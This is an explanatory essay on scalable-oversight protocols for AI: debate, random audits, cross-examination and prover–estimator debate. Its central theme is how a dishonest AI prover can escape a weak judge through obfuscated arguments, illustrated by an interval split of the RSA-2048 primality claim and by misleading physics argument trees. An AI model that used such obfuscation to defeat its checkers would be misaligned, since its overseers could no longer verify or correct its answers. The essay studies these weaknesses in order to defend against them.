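# Random audits, cross-examination and prover–estimator debate as checks on a prover that chooses its own decomposition

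## A strong prover, a weak judge and a tree of subclaims

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks whose results its supervisors cannot check for themselves. The problem arises in training, because a developer who wants to reward a model for correct answers needs to know which answers are correct, and also whenever someone has to act on an answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and then states, for each law, whether the company broke it. A human expert could read the same pages and grade the model's answers, but that is a lot of work for one training example. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a long contract drafted by a model, where every passage has to be right and only human judgement can settle whether it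 is.

The difficulty also arises between people. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares it to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then earns as much from a lazy answer that looks good as from a correct one.

One response borrows from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weak one that a statement is true. In the AI version, the powerful party is the prover, an AI system that gives an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims. The weak party is the judge (complexity theorists say "verifier"), a trusted person or small model that can check single steps but not the whole argument. Many protocols add an opponent, a second AI system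 rewarded for exposing errors in the prover's argument. The weakness of this setup is that the prover writes the argument and decides where each step begins and ends, so it can influence where an error would lie and how easy the error would be to see.

### Why a judge can check a step but not an answer

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule. A reader can easily check whether two entries put one speaker in two rooms at once, but may lack the attention, knowledge or time to certify in a single pass that a long schedule, or a long proof, contains no mistakes. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the prover has to produce the entire argument, while the checker only confirms that each subclaim is valid and follows from what came before.

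*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller example of the narrowing, in which one AI system submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function through that input, and the reviewer disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without understanding the program.

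Some evidence suggests that checking step by step catches more invalid proofs. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gave language-model checkers 21 research-level proofs, 10 of which experts had already graded as invalid. A checker that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. A checker that had to write out the justification of every step caught all 10, but it failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs, mostly because it lacked information about conventions that specialists leave unstated. A result from 21 hand-picked proofs suggests the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

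Human judges have done less well. The research organisation Ought (2020) showed each participant one step of an argument, hid the others, and asked how likely the claim was given the subclaims under it. Participants flagged some of the invalid arguments, but Zhang and colleagues report that judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The trees were at most two levels deep. Much of the theory, including the formal work on debate and that of Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by defining a human's verdict on a single question as the correct answer. Theorems about the protocol therefore can't establish whether the steps are small enough in practice for human judges.

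### From the root to the leaves

Take a conclusion that rests on 1,024 steps, each of which starts from the result of the step before. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed debate between AI systems as a method of oversight, showed how to rearrange such a chain into a shallow tree. The prover states the halfway result, the one it claims to have reached after step 512. The original claim, "these 1,024 steps lead from the starting point to the conclusion", then rests on two smaller ones:

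- steps 1 to 512 lead from the starting point to the halfway result;
- steps 513 to 1,024 lead from the halfway result to the conclusion.

The prover splits each half again, giving a new intermediate result at its midpoint. The tenth round of halving produces claims that each cover a single step and state its input and output, so the judge can check them without reading anything else. Together, the claims form a decomposition tree. The root is the answer, the children of each claim are the subclaims the prover offers to support it, and the leaves are the single-step claims. The tree in the example has depth 10 and contains 2,047 claims, of which 1,024 are leaves and 1,023 have children.

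Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the general form, in which a computation of *T* steps gives a binary tree of depth log₂ *T*. A claim *k* levels above the leaves covers 2ᵏ consecutive steps and is true exactly when both its children are. Other arguments give different kinds of trees. A claim about a drug, for example, may rest on what most of the published studies found, so it can be true even if a few of its children are false. The physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran allowed two to four subclaims per argument, all within 250 characters.

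Each extra level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves and one of depth 40 about a trillion. The running example is small enough for the prover to write out in full and for a patient judge to read, but larger trees exist only implicitly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI system's own computation can be short while the version a human could judge is too long for the system to produce. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes pictured one debater with a tree in their head and the other walking through it in search of a flawed leaf. If the second debater is good at this and still ends on a sound leaf, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound. In the running example, such a walk takes ten splits and reveals 20 subclaims, and the judge checks one step.

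### Who splits, who selects, who grades

Each protocol needs someone to decide how a claim breaks into subclaims, someone to choose which subclaim the parties expand or check next (selection), and someone to rule on the step where the process stops. The protocols assign these roles differently.

| Protocol | Splits a claim | Selects the next subclaim | Grades the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain written proof | Prover | Nobody; every step needs checking | Judge, on all 1,024 steps |
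| Recursive debate | Prover | Opponent | Judge, on one step |
| Random auditing | Prover | Chance, once the prover has fixed its argument | Judge, on the steps drawn |
| Cross-examination | Prover | Varies between versions | Judge, who also sees answers from separated copies of the prover |
| Prover–estimator debate | Prover | Prover | Judge, on one step |

The prover splits the argument in every row because the judge does not understand it well enough to do so. The rows differ mainly in who selects the subclaim to examine. For cross-examination, Barnes and colleagues did not specify this in their rules and, to be conservative, let the dishonest debater choose in their trials. The protection comes instead from allowing a debater to question a saved copy of the other side that does not know which branch the debate followed. Guan and colleagues remove the opponent and have the judge question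 the prover after restoring it to an earlier state.

In prover–estimator debate, the prover both splits the claim and chooses which subclaim to pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from earlier debate protocols, in which the opponent made that choice. Their opponent, the estimator, instead assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the prover has to find one that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover therefore gains control over selection but also takes on the burden of finding a mistake, so the estimator wins if the argument contains an error that neither side can find.

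### Completeness and soundness

Completeness and soundness describe how well a protocol works. A protocol is complete if an honest prover with a correct answer is guaranteed to succeed, and sound if a prover with a wrong answer is guaranteed to fail, whatever it does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since the judge can accept everything to get completeness or reject everything to get soundness.

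Both usually allow a small probability of error. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, an honest prover always convinces the judge, and a cheating one succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repetition lowers this bound. If the judge requires success in ten independent runs, a cheating prover gets through with probability at most 1 in 59,049, and an honest prover still always convinces the judge.

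This arithmetic fails if the judge makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who model the judge as a fallible person, observe that a longer review gives a false claim more checks to get past but also gives a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. If a judge wrongly rejects one correct step in a thousand, independently each time, an honest argument has a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten checks but only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving a check of all 1,024 steps. Checking every step can therefore greatly reduce completeness, even when the judge has time to do it.

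The provers covered by "whatever it does" in the definition of soundness depend on the type of soundness. Chen and colleagues distinguish statistical soundness, which holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in a feasible amount of time. Debate, by contrast, protects the judge only if one of the two AI systems argues competently for the truth. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they call an empirical matter that may vary between settings. Guan and colleagues object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models is trustworthy.

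Guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every question. For example, if the conference organiser draws one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it, any schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*, however the model arranged it, because the model can't influence the draw. An average-case guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions. Ordinary accuracy figures are of this kind, and *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that they give no guarantee about any particular question.

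A protocol can combine a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit et al., 2024) trains models to prove that their answers are correct. Its soundness guarantee holds for every input, while the model's success in proving correct answers holds with high probability over inputs from a given distribution. A user may sometimes get no proof, but will seldom get a false one. Prover–estimator debate offers weaker protection because its soundness guarantee is itself an average over questions. A prover with a 1 per cent error rate over a distribution could still err every time on one type of question, provided that type makes up no more than 1 per cent of the total. This may be tolerable for training, which also works on average reward, but it is less satisfactory for someone relying on the answer to a single consequential question.

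### Two ways for a split to fail

According to Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, a report on later experiments at OpenAI, in a bad argument tree either a child claim is false or the children are true but don't imply their parent.

The second failure is easy to overlook in the running example. Two correct halves make a correct whole only if the second child starts from the exact result the first one reaches. If it starts from a slightly different halfway result, every one of the 1,024 leaves may pass inspection and the conclusion may still be wrong. Arguments in ordinary language can fail this way in many more places. Barnes and Christiano found dishonest debaters making claims that were all correct but misleading in combination, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. Their remedy was to let debaters challenge the inference too, by asking which answer to the original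 question is better given the subquestions and their answers. A full check of the example therefore covers 1,023 inferences as well as 1,024 steps.

If every inference is sound, a false answer at the root must have a false child, which must have a false child in turn, and so on down to a false leaf. With exactly one false leaf, exactly one claim is false at each level, which makes 11 false claims among the 2,047. These claims form a path from the answer to the error, and the judge can follow it by choosing the false child at each of ten splits. That requires somebody who can tell which child is false, but in an obfuscated argument neither side can efficiently locate the error, even though both know it is there.

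## How a prover can hide an error by choosing the split

A prover with a wrong answer can defend it without knowing where its own argument fails, as long as the opponent doesn't know either. Barnes and Christiano set out the conditions for an obfuscated argument in 2020:

- both sides know that the conclusion is wrong;
- a small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that an unguided search is unlikely to reach one of those steps;
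- neither side knows where the flaws are, so the most an honest opponent can say about any given step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 steps in the running example is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one. The opponent then has to guess the false child at each of the ten splits, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right every time. After a single wrong guess, every remaining claim is true, so the prover can defend it honestly.

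The opponent's chance of finding an error grows only in proportion to the number of errors. With 16 false steps scattered at random, the opponent reaches one of them 1 time in 64. Barnes and colleagues give the general rule that each blind choice discards about half of the remaining errors, so the opponent will probably end on a sound step if the tree has many more levels than log₂ of the number of errors.

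In the debate protocols of that period, a debater who could not identify a flaw in the other side's argument lost. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore describes obfuscation as a way for the dishonest side to force a draw. Barnes told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that draws worried her as much as defeats, because a protocol that ends in a draw all the time is unusable.

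### Splitting "no factors" into intervals

In the standard illustration, a prover claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A small example is 8,051. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 8,051 is just under 90. The prover can therefore support "8,051 is prime" by claiming that no whole number from 2 to 45 divides it and that no whole number from 46 to 89 divides it. The inference is valid because these two subclaims together would prove the conclusion. But the second subclaim is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, and an opponent can find this error by trying each number in turn.

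Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a published challenge number of 617 digits. It is too large for anyone to try each possible factor, and nobody knows an efficient method of factoring such numbers; the security of RSA encryption depends on this. Both sides can still quickly establish that the number is not prime. For example, they can run the Miller–Rabin test, which every prime passes. A failure proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors.

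Both sides therefore know that at least one of the prover's intervals contains a factor. When the opponent picks an interval to dispute, the prover divides it into smaller intervals and again claims that all of them are empty. An opponent who could reliably pick the half that contains a factor each time would reach a factor of RSA-2048 after about a thousand picks, so winning the debate is as hard as factoring the number.

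The original question was easy, since the primality test answers it in moments. The difficulty comes entirely from the prover's decision to argue by intervals, which took no special skill. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the prover builds the argument efficiently, while refuting it is intractable for both sides. Barnes and colleagues had already described the general pattern. The honest side has an indirect proof that an object with a given property exists. The dishonest side denies this and divides the possibilities into cases. The honest side can't say which case is wrong without the object.

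Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a debate. The honest side can present the primality test with a fairly short proof that the test works, and the judge may well accept that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They found it harder to see what would reveal an obfuscated argument in physics.

### Concealed flaws, ambiguity and misleading truths

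A prover may also know exactly where its argument fails and hope that the opponent misses it. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of their protocol, asked about this case. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model. He argued that if the opponent can also inspect the prover's reasoning or context, the prover shouldn't be able to hide anything from it. He added that the assumption fails when the prover is a much stronger model, and that the protocol needs some guarantee that the opponent knows what the prover knows. Such a guarantee removes concealed flaws but not obfuscated ones, because the prover doesn't know where those are either.

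A prover can also hide an error in an ambiguous term, unlike in the RSA-2048 example, where the interval claims are precise. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or the ice alone. A subclaim was true under one reading but supported the argument only under the other, which made it false. The dishonest debater could switch readings depending on which part was attacked, so the error had no fixed place. Barnes and colleagues responded by adding cross-examination, which holds a debater to one reading.

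When claims are all true but mislead in combination, the error is in the inference from them to the parent claim. Barnes and colleagues report that dishonest arguments often made this error by breaking a physics problem down badly at the start. An opponent who understands the subject can point out the bad inference. An obfuscated argument may also contain a bad inference instead of a false leaf, but nobody can tell which of its many inferences is bad.

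### The physics debates

The problem arose in the OpenAI experiments before the researchers had named it. Barnes was arguing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that water from one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

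The experiments paired two debaters who knew physics with a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters could answer reliably, and that had no single decisive argument. They aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

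Early trials used workers from the online labour market Mechanical Turk, who tended to rush. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but free-form debates still didn't work reliably. For the later experiments, Barnes and Christiano screened online workers with a short test, accepting only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges were careful readers but not physicists.

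The structured format kept the judge's task small. In each round the debaters stated their claims and objections, and the next round covered only one of the disputed points. The ruling on the final round decided the whole debate. In the later version, judges saw a question, an answer from each side, and the subquestions and answers offered in support, then chose the better answer. They never saw the full tree.

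Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree has the wrong answer at its root, which the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to imply. They saw no easy way to find the flaw other than checking every node. At the early splits, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. They believed they could produce such a tree for every physics question they had studied, and sketched a general method for building one.

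This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers said nobody had systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in these trees. Barnes told Filan that they had written several such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not established the effect in a way that should necessarily convince other people. She thought she might recognise a suspicious argument in mechanics, where using energy is usually simpler than using forces, but would have no such instinct in quantum physics. The trees do show that obfuscation doesn't depend on cryptography, because ordinary-looking claims about ice and trains can produce it too.

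### Why honest arguments can look the same

A judge could guard against obfuscation by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this would also reject many correct answers. An honest argument for a true conclusion can also be so long that a random search would be unlikely to find a few errors, even though those errors would invalidate it. A dishonest opponent can then claim that the argument contains errors but say that it can't locate them.

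In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one side that thinks a fatal flaw is unlikely and another that thinks it is likely. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. Suppose the judge thinks a sound version of the running example and a version with one false step are equally likely, and then checks ten random steps. The sound version always passes and the flawed one passes 99 per cent of the time, so ten clean checks raise the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50 per cent to only about 50.25 per cent.

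Even when the debaters express their disagreement in probabilities, a large dispute at the root of the argument tree shrinks to a tiny one at the leaves. If an answer depends on 30 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the answer has a 74 per cent chance of being right. At 96 per cent per claim, the chance falls to 29 per cent. Barnes and Christiano found gaps of this size in an honest physics argument. They had expanded less than half of the tree and already had around 30 nodes, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. With 1,024 steps, the judge would have to tell an error rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

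Barnes and Christiano considered several features that might distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one. One is that the argument doesn't reflect how the debater actually reached its belief, but this is often true of honest arguments too. An expert may reach an answer by using shortcuts and instincts that a layperson has no reason to trust, and then has to construct a longer argument that avoids them. Honest arguments can also be long and depend heavily on every step. One about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf, and Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node.

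A judge could also refuse arguments that rest on notoriously hard problems such as factoring. This might deal with the RSA-2048 example, but the physics trees contain no such recognizable problem. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

A reader of their report proposed letting the honest side open a separate debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the honest side might be unable to justify its suspicion. A physicist, for example, may feel that an approach will turn messy simply because similar approaches have done so before. Barnes said in her interview with Filan that a debater would struggle to defend such a feeling. The debater could claim that its rule of thumb had worked well on both the first half and the second half of all the examples it had ever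 seen, and invite a challenge to either claim. Neither debater would remember enough of the examples to know which half to challenge, so an honest attempt to justify an intuition would produce another tree that nobody could search.

The honest side can escape the symmetry in one situation, when it can persuade the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. The opponent's failure to find one is then evidence that there is none. The short proof of the primality test may be such a case. In other cases, the honest side may not know whether its opponent could have found a flaw, or may know it only from an intuition that it can't convey.

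Accepting unresolved arguments, in which nobody has shown a flaw, therefore breaks soundness, and rejecting them breaks completeness for honest arguments of the same shape. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated, though this also excludes some honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept some of that loss in prover–estimator debate, where an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to overturn. The protocol requires this because it cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable.

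### What efficient debaters can establish

Before these experiments, debate had looked far more powerful in theory. Irving and colleagues compared oversight methods by the problems they can settle with a polynomial-time judge, whose effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A judge who evaluates answers directly can settle problems in NP, the class of problems with short proofs that are easy to check. Debate with optimal play can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long.

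Those results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false child at a split. The original hope was that real AI systems, though limited, would have good enough representations to navigate trees far too large to write down. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

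MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after the two characters in its definition. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random numbers, and can't ask any questions. MA contains NP, and complexity theorists generally expect PSPACE to be much larger than either, though nobody has proved this.

If neither side can locate a flaw, the opponent's choice of subclaim is no better than a random one. Random choices expose a bad argument if it is small enough to search, or if a wrong conclusion would require many flawed steps. But in those cases debate is unnecessary, because the prover can write out the whole argument and a checker can examine it, as in a Merlin–Arthur protocol. Barnes and Christiano argue for this limit by analogy with complexity theory and don't prove it.

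Barnes and Christiano suggest that the checker could be a model trained to imitate a human judge, so the limit would depend more on computing power than on human patience. Such a model could check all 1,024 steps and 1,023 inferences in the running example, but a tree of depth 40 might be too large. Debate could therefore still verify arguments too large for an unaided person, though those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

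A reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, then quote from each other's during the debate. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down, so it can't handle problems beyond the complexity class MA. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, has a similar limitation. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' code-review example, the code's author would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

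*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives part of this pessimism a formal basis. It treats human judgement as a black box, which a protocol can query but whose inner workings it cannot use. It proves that the number of queries needed to find a flawed subclaim grows with the sensitivity of the argument, a measure of how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If the prover says that exactly 50 do, a single bad paper among them reverses the result, so the opponent has to check all 50. In the running example, where a claim fails if either child does, the paper's bound is on the order of 2¹⁰ queries, about as many as there are steps, unless the conclusion also has a less sensitive argument.

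Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check in this way. An expert can often be rightly 90 per cent confident in an answer but unable to write, in any reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence through steps a layperson can verify. The expert can argue compactly by using concepts that experience has given them reason to trust. An AI system that has learned its own concepts from data may be in the same position.

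### Barnes's two hopes

Obfuscation remained an open problem in 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) said that researchers were still studying whether a change to debate could avoid it. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover–estimator debate that year, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split up arguments. She believed the protocol left the examples from 2020 unsolved, and she restated the remaining hope in two forms.

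One possibility is that obfuscated arguments will rarely matter in practice. They may be hard to construct for an arbitrary false claim, and Barnes found it plausible that her own method of constructing them would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Alternatively, the honest side may nearly always have another argument that is compact and does not depend on every step. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find. In one from Christiano, a system learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation, and its evidence for a word's meaning may be spread over everything it has read.

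There is little experimental evidence on how common the problem is. Irving replied to Barnes that studies of scalable oversight since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect it. The small number of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that obfuscation is rare.

Barnes's other hope is for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters could have found a flaw had there been one. A debater who understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof of the primality test is correct, so it would know which branch to follow to a mistake, but in the interval argument it has no comparable way to know which interval contains a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference would let the judge trust some arguments that are both long and fragile, because the debaters could use their own concepts to search for flaws. It would not help with anything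 that a model knows but cannot support with an argument people can understand.

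## Letting an opponent pick the step to expand

In recursive debate, the prover splits its argument in half, and the opponent names the half it says is false. The prover then has to split that half, and they continue until the dispute covers a single step, which the judge rules on. An opponent who can tell a false subclaim from a true one therefore doesn't have to search the prover's argument.

Suppose the prover makes a mistake at step 700 of the running example and reasons correctly from the mistaken result. It first states the result after step 512. This is right, so the opponent disputes steps 513 to 1,024. The prover's result after step 768 is wrong, so the opponent disputes steps 513 to 768. The result after step 640, the next midpoint, is right, which leaves steps 641 to 768. The disputed stretch then shrinks to 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 steps, and in the tenth round the opponent picks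 step 700. The judge looks at the input and output of that step and sees that the output doesn't follow from the input.

At each split, the opponent disputes the first half if the prover's midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right. The disputed stretch therefore always starts from a correct result and ends in a wrong one, so once it is a single step long, that step must be an error. Misstating a midpoint doesn't help the prover, because it only puts an error in the first half. An honest prover with a correct answer can defend whichever half the opponent disputes, since both halves are true at every split.

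Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure by counting the prime numbers below some large number. The prover states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. The opponent says which of the two counts is wrong, and the prover divides that range again, until they disagree about whether one number is prime. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests that number. For the primes below 2²⁰⁰, this takes 200 rounds.

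### Why the proof needs unlimited debaters

The 2018 proof that debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE treats debate as a game between a prover and an opponent. If the prover may make one statement, the answer is yes when there is a statement that the judge accepts, which gives the class NP. If the opponent may reply, the answer is yes when there is a statement that the judge accepts for every reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". Complexity theorists already knew that formulas with polynomially many of these alternations capture PSPACE, so debates with polynomially many turns do too.

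Such a formula means only that a winning statement exists. A debater still has to find it, so the theorem needs debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent can tell which half has the wrong count if it knows the right one. But for numbers below 2²⁰⁰, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, which is far beyond any computer. A real opponent would therefore have to guess which half is wrong, even though the judge's share of the work remains easy.

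Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded that, in theory, the models' ability and training limit debate, rather than the judge. They compared the judge to an amateur Go player who estimates which of two professionals is better. The amateur can't evaluate their moves, but the result of their game is informative because both players are strong. The halving protocol likewise depends on the opponent's strength at every choice.

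### Two servers and a referee

Cryptographers have used the same kind of search in a setting where the opponent's task is feasible. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a weak client who pays several powerful servers to run the same program. Their method, refereed delegation of computation, guarantees the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one.

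*VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, has the client act as a referee when two servers report different outcomes. For a program of 1,024 steps, the client asks both servers for the state of the computation after step 512. If they agree, it asks about step 768, and if they disagree, about step 256. Ten such questions identify a step where the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. Such a step must exist because the servers started from the same input and finished with different outputs. The client checks that step and from then on ignores the server that got it wrong.

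The state of a large program may contain far more data than the client can read, so each server sends a short fingerprint of the state, computed with a collision-resistant hash function. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint, so the fingerprint commits the server to one state before the client asks about the next. The resulting guarantee holds only against servers that can't break the hash function. According to *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a prototype called Quin applied the method to ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers and was efficient enough for practical use. VerSum adapted the search to computations over logs that keep growing, such as the record of Bitcoin transactions.

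The client finds the error by comparing what the two servers report, so neither server has to choose which step to expand, and the honest server can win without examining the other's work. This works because the computation is deterministic, meaning the program and its input fix a single correct state after every step. If the servers disagree about the state after step 512, one of them made a mistake by then, and the honest server recorded the correct state when it ran the program itself.

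In a natural-language argument, the opponent usually has no such record. Two experts may reach opposite conclusions by arguments that have no steps in common, so the opponent has no "result after step 512" to compare with the prover's. It may know from a primality test that a number is composite without knowing which interval contains a factor. Even in an exactly specified computation, random draws cause problems because two honest servers that draw separately can reach different states. Irving and colleagues note that their halving protocol for simulations works only when the simulation is deterministic.

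### Writing the whole argument out

An opponent that can't compare the prover's argument with its own may still be able to read every step of the prover's. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) builds on this possibility. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge can both do their parts efficiently. The efficient honest debater must win even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The 2018 theorem didn't guarantee this, because it allowed protocols in which the honest side could win only by brute-force search.

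In the simplest version, the prover writes a full transcript of its computation. The opponent then points to one entry it considers wrong and the earlier entries that entry depends on, and the judge checks only this part. An honest opponent finds the wrong entry by running the computation itself. For a computation of *T* steps, each honest debater does work on the order of *T* log *T*, only a little more than solving the problem alone would take. In the running example, the judge checks one of the prover's 1,024 entries.

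The 2024 paper also gives a halving version, in which the prover states only the midpoints that the opponent's choices require, but the judge has to read each of these states in full. With a written transcript, the judge doesn't have to read full states, which matters when they are large.

Both versions treat human judgement as a black box. The debaters can predict how a person would answer any question about a step, while the judge puts its question to actual people. If the same question always gets the same answer, the judge needs only a constant number of human answers, however long the computation is. This number determines how much human labour a developer needs for each training example. After training, no human judge would be involved, and users would rely on the prover's answer unless the opponent objected.

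The debaters' ability to predict human judgement extends the protocol to some arguments in natural language. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The prover draws up and justifies a plan, then carries it out in writing:

- find the studies on the subject;
- drop those with clear methodological flaws;
- keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks;
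- combine their results statistically.

The opponent reads the prover's text and objects to a step that people would reject, without having to produce its own analysis. When the prover drops a study as flawed, for example, it must estimate what share of people would agree. If the estimate is three quarters and the opponent objects, human raters judge the decision, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

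Over *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* in each estimated probability can add up to a large change in the final answer. The protocol therefore covers only computations that are *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *K* times δ. Averaging many people's answers easily meets this condition, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

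Under this condition, the number of human answers grows with *K*² and, for a fixed *K*, doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even when *K* is 1, though, the protocol's constants require about 20 million samples of human judgement on the one disputed step. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce this number, but the theorem establishes only how it grows, not that collecting so many answers is practical. The success rates are also modest. An honest prover with a correct answer convinces the judge with probability at least 3/5 and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5, although repeated runs and a majority vote can widen the gap.

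The main drawback is that the prover has to write out its whole argument, however long. The theorems apply only to arguments that people could in principle have verified by reading the full transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some protocol could give the honest side an efficient strategy without a full transcript, which prover–estimator debate later tried to do. They also concede that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgement, and they ask how much of the guarantee would hold if people answered some questions wrongly.

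### How little the judge has to read

The judge can ignore most of a long written argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much the judge must read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, for the side with the right answer to have a winning strategy against any opposition. The messages can be any length.

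Suppose a computation is a circuit of 1,024 gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The prover writes down the value of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 10 bits to identify that gate, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and 3 more for the gate's claimed value and the values of its two inputs. The total is 13 bits, and for a circuit of *s* gates the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

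For shallow circuits, the debaters can instead work down from the output to the input, as in recursive debate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so if the debaters disagree about its output, the one who says 0 must name an input that is 0. An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1, so the one who says 1 must name an input that is 1. For a circuit of depth 10, the judge reads 11 bits, one for each choice and one for the input bit at the end. Every claim in the running example works like an AND gate because it needs both its children, so the opponent always chooses which child to expand.

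According to the paper's main theorem, debate can settle a problem with a number of queries proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the input length, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that may depend on *n* but not on the particular input.

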